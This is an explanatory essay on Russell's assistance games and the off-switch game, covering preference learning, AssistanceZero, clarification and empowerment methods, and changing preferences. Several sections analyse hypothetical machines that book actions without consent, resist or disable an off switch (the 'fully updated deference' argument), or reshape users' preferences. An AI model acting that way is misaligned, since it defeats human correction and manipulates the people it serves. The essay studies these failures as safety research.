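# Russell's "Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence" and the open problems of assistance games

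## The chapter's argument and how an assistance game works

"Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence" is a book chapter by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used artificial intelligence textbook. It discusses how to build machines that stay useful and controllable as they become more capable than people. Russell proposes that such machines should work to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and should learn about them from what people do. He formalizes this proposal as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is.

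The chapter is the first in Muggleton and Chater's collection *Human-like machine intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The book grew out of a British research network and a series of workshops between 2016 and 2019, and is meant to reduce the mismatch between human and machine reasoning (Muggleton and Chater, 2022, abstract). After an introduction, the chapter has sections on artificial intelligence, "1001 Reasons to Pay No Attention" and "Solutions", which covers assistance games, the off-switch game, and acting with unknown preferences. "Reasons for Optimism", "Obstacles" and "Looking Further Ahead" follow, and then the conclusion. Russell (2022) argues for the same proposal in *If We Succeed*, an open-access essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and lists the problems it leaves open.

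### The standard model and Russell's alternative

AI researchers borrowed their definition of intelligence from theories of human rationality, in which an action is intelligent if it is likely to achieve the actor's objectives. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner that minimizes travel time fits this model, and so does a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Control theory, statistics and economics follow the same pattern.

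Russell calls the standard model "a mistake", despite its successes, because people can state an objective completely only in artificial settings such as board games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a cleaning robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Such errors are worse in a more capable machine, because it finds more ways to satisfy the objective as written and has more power to prevent anyone from correcting it. Almost any objective gives it a reason to prevent correction, since a machine that is off achieves nothing ("You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it in his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*).

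In the same slides Russell gives three principles for a replacement:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What the machine learns about them comes from human behavior.

In the essay, "behavior" includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and even the objects and social structures that people have made. A machine of this kind does not adopt a person's desires as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help that person get coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

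Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can learn more about what people want. If it can't, it does best to pursue the average of the possible objectives, and it behaves exactly like a standard-model machine with that average as its fixed objective. If it can, waiting, asking and watching become valuable as ways to learn. For Russell, the main difference between the two models is therefore that the machine keeps getting information about people's preferences from them while it is running.

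### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers later switched to "assistance game" because "cooperative" has another meaning in game theory, according to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. The game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine;
- a rule for the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
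- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, where θ encodes what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from a prior that both the human and the machine know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the current state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The basic game has one human, whose θ never changes.

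A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the machine to ask questions, but teaching and asking can both increase the shared reward, because the machine produces more of it when it knows more about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ, rather than on the full history. The proof imagines a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. These rules cover all of the human's private information, because θ is the only thing that the human knows and the machine does not. The coordinator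 then faces a problem with one decision maker and one hidden quantity, which is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden quantity summarize everything in the past that matters for the future. Because the coordinator has seen exactly what the machine has seen, those probabilities are the machine's belief.

This also makes the game easier to solve. When two cooperating players each hold private observations, the general problem can take doubly exponential time, while the coordinator's problem has only one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. Even so, *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier work used about ten or fewer values of θ.

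Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a further difficulty. An optimal pair of policies assumes that the two players can agree on it before the human sees θ, but nobody can program a person to follow a policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies players who learn separately over many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, and the machine sees the action and responds. The paper's algorithms guarantee, in the long run, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds the shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think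 is false. The guarantee requires the human to run a learning algorithm too, so it does not extend to people who act as they please.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), one of two existing methods that resemble the assistance game, infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. The machine only observes, and IRL usually assumes that the person acts as well as possible for their own purposes, as if no one were learning from them. In an assistance game, the person can act to inform the machine, and the machine can interpret the action accordingly.

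In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers rely on heavily, people compare a model's responses, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training pushes the model towards high scores. RLHF is closer to the standard model because people's preferences are collected before the model is put to use, and training treats the fitted reward as the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes replies from Russell, argues that replacing the fitted reward with a belief over θ that keeps updating is not straightforward, because training by gradient descent offers no natural place to put one. Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, still contain an old-fashioned search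 through possible moves.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-move game to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine starts with a uniform belief over values of θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Russell works out the case of θ = 0.49, in which the human slightly prefers staples.

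| The human makes | Immediate worth | The machine then makes | Worth of that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making two staples is the human's best immediate choice, but the machine can infer from it only that θ is low, and the best response to a low θ is 90 staples. Making one of each is immediately worth 0.02 less to the human, but it lets the machine infer that θ is close to one half, which raises the total by 4.08.

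The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. IRL assumes that the person ignores the machine, and such a person would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A person who understands how the machine learns therefore has good reason to violate IRL's assumption.

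Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a larger test, in which a machine running IRL watched a demonstrator steer around a grid and then navigated alone. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the machine estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after demonstrations chosen to be instructive than after demonstrations that headed for the highest reward. The result shows that good teaching would help, but the demonstrators were simulated, so it provides little evidence about how well people teach.

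### The off-switch game

In the paperclip game, the human gives up a little reward to inform the machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine should give up control to gain information. Their machine is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off, which is also worth 0.

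Suppose that the human never errs and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. For every value of U, this is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so it is also at least as good on average. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, a result known as the off-switch theorem.

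In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and its belief about the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice's veto removes the 40 percent chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

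The theorem requires the human's answer to depend on U. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's average value, and the machine could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. Deference is worthwhile because the human's answer carries information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a general theorem about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good published in 1967, someone who maximizes expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, because the evidence either leaves the best choice unchanged or reveals a better one.

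Neth observes that the comparison is inexact. A machine that defers learns the human's answer but also gives up the freedom to act against it. This makes no difference if the human never makes mistakes, since the machine would follow the answer anyway. It matters when the human can make mistakes or knows less than the machine about the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side may see things the other does not, a machine can sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown even though the human reasons perfectly.

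### When the machine becomes certain

The machine has less incentive to defer when it has less doubt. If the assistant's belief about the hotel instead runs from −10 to +90, it is 90 percent sure that Alice would like it. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the advantage of asking drops from 8 to 0.5. If the belief runs from 0 to 100, the advantage disappears. These calculations use only the assistant's belief, not Alice's actual preference. An assistant that is wrongly certain she would like the hotel therefore gains nothing by asking, and any drawback to asking, even a minute's delay, makes booking without her consent the better option by its calculations.

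A little noise has the same effect even when the assistant is well short of certain. Neth supposes that Alice's answer misleads the assistant with a small probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself. If the assistant is 90 percent sure, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, that is less than the 40 it gets from booking without asking. At 2 percent, the assistant would lose nothing by listening to her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth adds that some machines might not value evidence. Good's theorem assumes a machine that is sure to update its belief by the rules of probability, which is computationally intractable in general. The theorem also fails for decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case.

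The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group, has taken the objection further under the name "fully updated deference", which Astral Codex Ten sets out. The off-switch game leaves out the option of the machine refusing to be switched off, collecting evidence until there is none left worth having, and then acting on what it has learned. The machine would expect this to be better than shutdown, since it will eventually know whatever people could have told it. If its prior and its way of learning are faulty, it will settle on a wrong objective, and because it can foresee that it will settle, it has a reason to resist from the start. In the blog post's example, a machine considers only whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people recoil from the blue paperclips, it can ask for their favorite color and carry on. The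 off switch is the only source of information about U in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, and they had themselves noted that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

Russell's main reply is that the machine should start from a weak prior and converge gradually. The paperclip example works only because the designers gave every other human preference a probability of zero. If the prior kept the true preferences possible, the machine could treat people's horror as evidence. The formal results also depend on the prior. Russell states that a machine solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to people under certain assumptions about which rewards its prior allows for and how that prior is biased. Russell also argued that a prior which excludes the true preferences but includes some that differ from them by 0.1 percent would still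 give people at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit. As for the missing option, Russell treats "keep observing" as another action the machine can propose. Unless the machine is already sure that people would agree, it does better to ask, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, people have no reason to object.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning well before it is certain, once the benefit of more evidence no longer outweighs the downside of gathering it. It then maximizes the average of the goals it still considers possible. Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. With a perfect rule, people would not need to stop the machine, but they still would not be able to.

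The two sides accept much the same mathematics but disagree about how well people can specify a prior. Russell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a belief that includes the truth can still move away from it if the machine misreads the behavior it learns from. The 99.9 percent figure is also safe only if the two sets of preferences nearly agree about every possible outcome. Preferences that leave out one thing people care about may match the true ones in all familiar situations but diverge badly in the outcome that a powerful machine would choose. Neth argues that the proposal was attractive because designers would no longer have to write down human preferences correctly, but that writing down a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

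Designers cannot solve this problem by making the machine permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a machine serves people best when its uncertainty matches its evidence. More doubt strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Rather than deriving deference from uncertainty, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference and access to the off switch separate objectives that rank above the machine's task, so that no confidence about the task can outweigh them. The guarantee then depends on designers stating those objectives correctly, the kind of demand Russell hoped to avoid.

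### Acting with unknown preferences

A machine can act on a person's behalf even if it knows very little about what people want. Russell gives the example of a robot asked to fetch coffee. The request is evidence that, other things being equal, the person values coffee more than the robot would have supposed without it. The robot does not need to know what everything else in the building is worth, provided that it leaves everything else as it was.

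The robot has a positive reason to leave things alone, because people have long been arranging the world to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been avoiding it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) turns this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The algorithm takes the state in which the robot first finds its surroundings, simulates how people with various preferences would have acted up to that moment, and assigns higher probability to the preferences that make the observed state likely. A blanket penalty on side effects would discourage good changes along with bad ones, but this method can distinguish between them. In small test environments, it also inferred tasks that the robot should perform without being asked. The method needs a sound model of what people were able to change, because otherwise the robot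 could infer that people wanted the diseases that have persisted for centuries.

Russell also claims that even a machine with no knowledge of human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand what the human is able to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds an assistant on this principle alone. The assistant does not try to infer the person's goal, and instead acts to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens next. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks and scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. More control nearly always helps the player in a game like that, but in other settings a method that ignores what people value cannot distinguish an option they would be glad to have from one they would regret using.

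## Learning what people want when they make mistakes

A machine that learns preferences from behavior needs to know how closely people's behavior follows their preferences. Russell illustrates this with a chess game in which one player makes a move that lets the opponent force a win. If the machine assumes that people play perfectly, it must conclude that the player wanted to lose.

A machine that allows for mistakes can conclude that a player who makes a losing move probably still wants to win. Suppose that 99 percent of players want to win, and that in this position they make the losing move 30 percent of the time. The other 1 percent want to lose and make it 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 players, 297 make the move by mistake and 9 make it on purpose. The move therefore raises the probability that a player wants to lose from 1 percent to only about 3 percent (9 out of 306).

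This conclusion depends heavily on the 30 percent. Each losing move triples the odds that the player wants to lose, so after a beginner makes five of them, a machine that treats them as independent evidence raises the probability from 1 percent to 71 percent. But beginners who want to win may also make such moves 90 percent of the time, in which case the five moves are no evidence and the probability should stay at 1 percent. The machine therefore needs an accurate human model, meaning an assumption about how a person with given preferences acts.

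The most common human model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often, so serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. In this model, a person allows an action worth U to them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone they are. They make the right choice 73 percent of the time when U equals β, and 95 percent of the time when U is three times β. As β increases from zero, the person goes from never making mistakes to choosing almost at random.

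Russell argues that a realistic model also needs to include how people organize their activities. Someone writing an essay commits to the essay, then to a subtask such as the introduction, then to a sentence, and finally to the keystrokes, without comparing every possible sequence of words. At any moment a person is partway through several such hierarchies, and may abandon any of these commitments. An action that looks like a poor choice among everything the person could be doing may be a good step in their current subtask, so a machine has to identify that subtask before it can infer their preferences from the action.

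### How mistakes affect deference

Mistakes also reduce the value of asking. In the hotel example with values from −40 to +60, booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 18 if Alice never errs. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth to her. Good bookings then contribute 0.6 × 30 × (1 − e), and bad ones she wrongly allows contribute 0.4 × (−20) × e. Asking is therefore worth 18 − 26e, so booking at once is better when e exceeds about 31 percent. For the assistant that was already 90 percent sure, the limit was only about 1.2 percent.

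Noisy rationality makes Alice's mistakes rarer when more is at stake, so deferring to her is worth more than it would be if she erred equally often on all bookings. With β = 10, she errs about 14 percent of the time on average, mostly on bookings that matter little to her, and asking her is worth about 16.5. With the same error rate on every booking, asking would be worth about 14.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general condition for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the machine's next best option is

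Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's sensitivity to U, and this benefit grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. If Δ is negative, the machine acts without permission when μ is positive and switches itself off when μ is negative.

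It is not always desirable for a machine to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they argue that it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decision would carry little information. The same reasoning is less reassuring when the passenger is a competent adult, because it depends on the machine's estimate of how error-prone the passenger is, and a machine that underestimates the passenger's competence will override vetoes it should have accepted.

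In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a machine that must first learn a person's utility from a list of their choices. In their example, the person compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter and sometimes chooses wrongly at random, more often when two recipes are almost equally good. The machine estimates the person's tastes from these comparisons, then adopts a new recipe, keeps the old one, or defers to the person. If the person can err, deferring can be optimal only if the machine has some uncertainty. Even then, it may not be, because the person may make too many mistakes for their answer to be useful.

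Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 such games, with 30 noisy comparisons in each. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while machines that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. The result supports Russell's emphasis on uncertainty, although it assumes that the machine knows the prior and the amount of noise in the person's choices.

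### Why behavior alone is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a machine cannot learn both the human model and the preferences without further assumptions, however long it watches people. An agent that always takes the best action according to a reward R behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action according to −R, because the worst action under −R is the best action under R. A third agent, which has no preferences and follows a fixed set of habits, can also behave in the same way.

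Observing more behavior does not help. All three explanations assign the same probability to everything the person does, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. The choice between them matters because a machine that accepted −R would work against the person it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that preferring simpler explanations would not settle the question. A description of a perfect maximizer needs only a small change to describe a perfect minimizer, and both descriptions are probably simpler than an accurate account of human preferences and error.

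Asking people what they want does not solve the problem either, because answers are also behavior. The machine has to assume that people usually say what they mean.

Choices leave a milder ambiguity even when people make no mistakes. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, choices between options reveal only how a person ranks them. But an assistant deciding whether to ask about a hotel needs to know how good or bad the booking might be. Mistakes can provide some of this information, since people confuse two options more often when the options are close in value. The machine can then estimate how far apart the options are from how often people confuse them, but only if its model of how people make mistakes is right.

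One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that designers can supply the missing assumptions. Noisy rationality assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the perfect minimizer, but it handles systematic mistakes badly. If a beginner falls into the same trap in nine games out of ten, a noisily rational model treats the trap as the beginner's preferred outcome. This is why Russell wants machines to take account of people's actual cognitive mechanisms, such as their limited ability to look ahead. Behavior alone cannot show that someone has such a limit rather than a preference for the outcome, so designers still have to supply some of the assumptions.

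Another reply is to learn the human model from people whose goals are already known. If researchers assign the goal, they can see how people depart from the best way of reaching it. The researchers still have to assume that people pursue the assigned goal, but this assumption is often reasonable in an experiment.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, takes this approach in the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person sees the blueprint. They gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, so the assistant cannot keep a separate probability for each.

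The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated human, but it produced assistants that built almost nothing. An assistant that does not know the blueprint places many blocks wrongly at first, so it mainly learns to stop placing them. Even after extensive tuning, the best PPO assistant built only about 7 percent of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

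Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, whose search needs to know what each move will lead to and how good the result will be. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make two predictions from the history of play:

- which type of block belongs at each location, with a probability for each type;
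- what the human will do next.

The search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each of the assistant's possible actions. The network also learns to suggest promising actions and to estimate how well the game will go from a given point. With the same simulated human, the resulting assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers removed the search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

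The simulated human still had to resemble real people, so the researchers recorded five people building houses from assigned blueprints in 18 sessions, half of them with an expert human assistant. They then compared eight human models. Two were trained on the reward alone, one with PPO to approximate Boltzmann rationality and the other with AlphaZero. Three were trained to imitate the recorded players, using the sessions without an assistant, the sessions with one, or both. The last three each combined one of these imitation models with a search for actions that earn more reward. The table shows how well the models predicted the actions of people building alone, and how much of the house the models completed by themselves. For the imitation and combined models, it shows only the versions trained on all the sessions.

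| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people do and predicted their actions poorly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built more slowly than people do. Adding search to imitation brought its speed close to people's and made its predictions only slightly less accurate.

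The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with imitation and search did best overall. This is direct evidence that a wrong human model makes an assistant less useful, and it counts against the most common model in the field. But the test partners were also simulations, and most of them were derived from the same recordings.

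For the study with real people, the researchers used the assistant trained with the last model in the table. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, versus 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

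The study shows that assistance games can work with real people and very many possible goals, but in a setting that avoids the hardest problems of human error. Each participant had a complete blueprint, so what they wanted was clear and a misplaced block was plainly a mistake. All the tasks were of one kind. The comparison with RLHF is also incomplete, because the imitation-trained assistant corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before people's ratings are used. The researchers left out the later stages because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The results therefore do not establish that assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF does.

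### When an assistant should ask

The same paper sketches how to train a chatbot with an assistance game. The actions would be messages, θ would be a written description of the user's task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar game to an existing language model without training it further. The assistant uses a method called REVOIR to decide whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask a question first.

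REVOIR has the language model propose several interpretations of the request and give each a weight, which serves as the assistant's belief. For each possible question, it then simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the burden of reading and answering the question. This is the calculation from the hotel example, carried out in ordinary language. It differs from simply trying to reduce uncertainty, because the assistant can learn a lot about the user from an answer that doesn't change what it should do.

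Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR's score fell to around 50 percent.

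In a second test, the assistant answered ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because answering and waiting for a correction was often just as informative. On a small Llama model, every other method tested asked more than REVOIR. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not consistently improve its answers, and it asked for very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings.

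Language models played the users in all these experiments. REVOIR does not need a perfect human model, since it worked when the assistant's model of the user differed from the simulated user, and also when the user was inattentive. But two language models may share assumptions about how people talk that real people do not. In 72 of 89 cases, human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

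### Helping without inferring rewards

Preferences are hard to infer from imperfect behavior, so an assistant could try to help without inferring them. The empowerment method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* increases the person's influence on what happens next, measured by how much an observer can learn about the future from the person's current action.

In one kitchen in the Overcooked experiments, this assistant scored 91, an assistant that moved at random scored 69, and one that inferred the person's reward scored 39. A mistaken inference can therefore be worse than none, at least in a game with a simulated partner. The method still relies partly on a model of people, since the proof that empowerment raises their average reward assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes. The paper also warns that empowerment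 can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer options for vacations, but an assistant should not try to stop them for that reason.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to programming assistants. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well but later includes a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They trained the assistant to supply the longest continuation that stayed above a set level of probability, then stop. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the next real choice to the programmer.

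Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the programmers said they would prefer to use the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. The study used only competitive programming problems and did not include an assistant that tried to infer the programmer's goal.

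Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's control over the future replaces their unknown reward. This avoids having to decide what a mistake reveals about someone's preferences, but the assistant can still repeat the mistake. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on programs that a language model wrote as attempted solutions, including those that failed. If a bug is common enough to be predictable, the method trains the assistant to suggest it.

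## Preferences that change, and machines that could change them

The basic assistance game does not allow for a change of mind, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. If someone gives up meat, the machine must treat this as evidence of what the person wanted all along, or as a mistake. But people's preferences change with experience, which Russell calls plasticity. It is therefore unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those they have in 2035, or some average over time. A machine might also gradually mold people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda lead people to comply with those in power.

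Russell also finds it hard to explain how anyone could change their preferences rationally. People act on the preferences they have at the time, so someone who changes theirs becomes less likely to carry out their present wishes for the future. Yet newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, so people must acquire most of theirs somehow. Russell suggests that they do this partly through a process like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing the preferences that would explain the behavior of those around them. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) mentions evidence that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. This fits Russell's suggestion but does not show how the shift happens.

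Some people want their preferences to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in all things but would like to value it slightly less. Giang could achieve this by spending more time with a friend who strikes a better balance. Russell's puzzle is less severe here because the change would fulfill a wish Giang already has, but many preferences change without any such wish.

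### Two selves who disagree

Suppose a service recommends articles to a reader for ten days. Articles that suit her present tastes are worth 6 a day to her, or 60 in total. The service could instead spend two days reshaping her tastes, days that are worth nothing to her, and then supply cheap articles for eight days. The cheap articles are worth 9 a day by her new tastes and 2 a day by her old ones. The original articles would be worth only 3 a day by her new tastes.

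| Plan | Worth by her old tastes | Worth by her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Serve her present tastes | 60 | 30 |
| Reshape her tastes | 16 | 72 |

The two selves rank the plans in opposite order. Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting θ change from step to step, partly in response to what the machine does. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every θ the person could come to have. The machine in their model already knows every possible θ and what would bring it about, so learning more about the person would not resolve the conflict.

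The numbers also don't determine whether the influence is bad. They would fit equally well if a teacher spent two dull days introducing the reader to poetry. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story but keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

### Rules for choosing among selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a machine should optimize, and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the machine too cautious. The table applies several rules to the reader, including two versions of Pettigrew's proposed weighted mix. Serving her present tastes is worth 60 under every rule, because it leaves those tastes unchanged.

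| Rule | Serve | Reshape | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial self judges the whole period | 60 | 16 | Serve |
| Her present self judges each day | 60 | 72 | Reshape |
| Her final self judges the whole period | 60 | 72 | Reshape |
| Weighted mix, three-quarters on her initial self | 60 | 30 | Serve |
| Weighted mix, equal weight on each day's self | 60 | 60.8 | Reshape |
| No influence on her tastes | 60 | Forbidden | Serve |

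The rule of serving a person's initial self protects the reader, but it can also trap people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if exposure turned him into a believer. If Bob is already a believer when the machine learns his preferences, under this rule it should keep him one, and convert him again if he loses interest. Following the rule can even mean changing someone. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A machine that serves the initial Derek will encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

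**The present self.** Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks roughly follow this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The rule favors changing the user's preferences whenever the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Over H days, reshaping the reader's tastes yields 9(H − 2) and serving them yields 6H, so reshaping yields more when H is greater than 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent switch from one to the other. A machine that plans far enough ahead will make the switch if the new set allows a higher long-run average reward.

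A machine that plans only a few days ahead would not try to change the reader's tastes, but short planning encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system with a short planning horizon chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

**The final self.** People are often better able to judge an experience after having it, but this rule ignores the objections they had beforehand. It favors converting Bob even if the machine plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to RLHF, in which people rate a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

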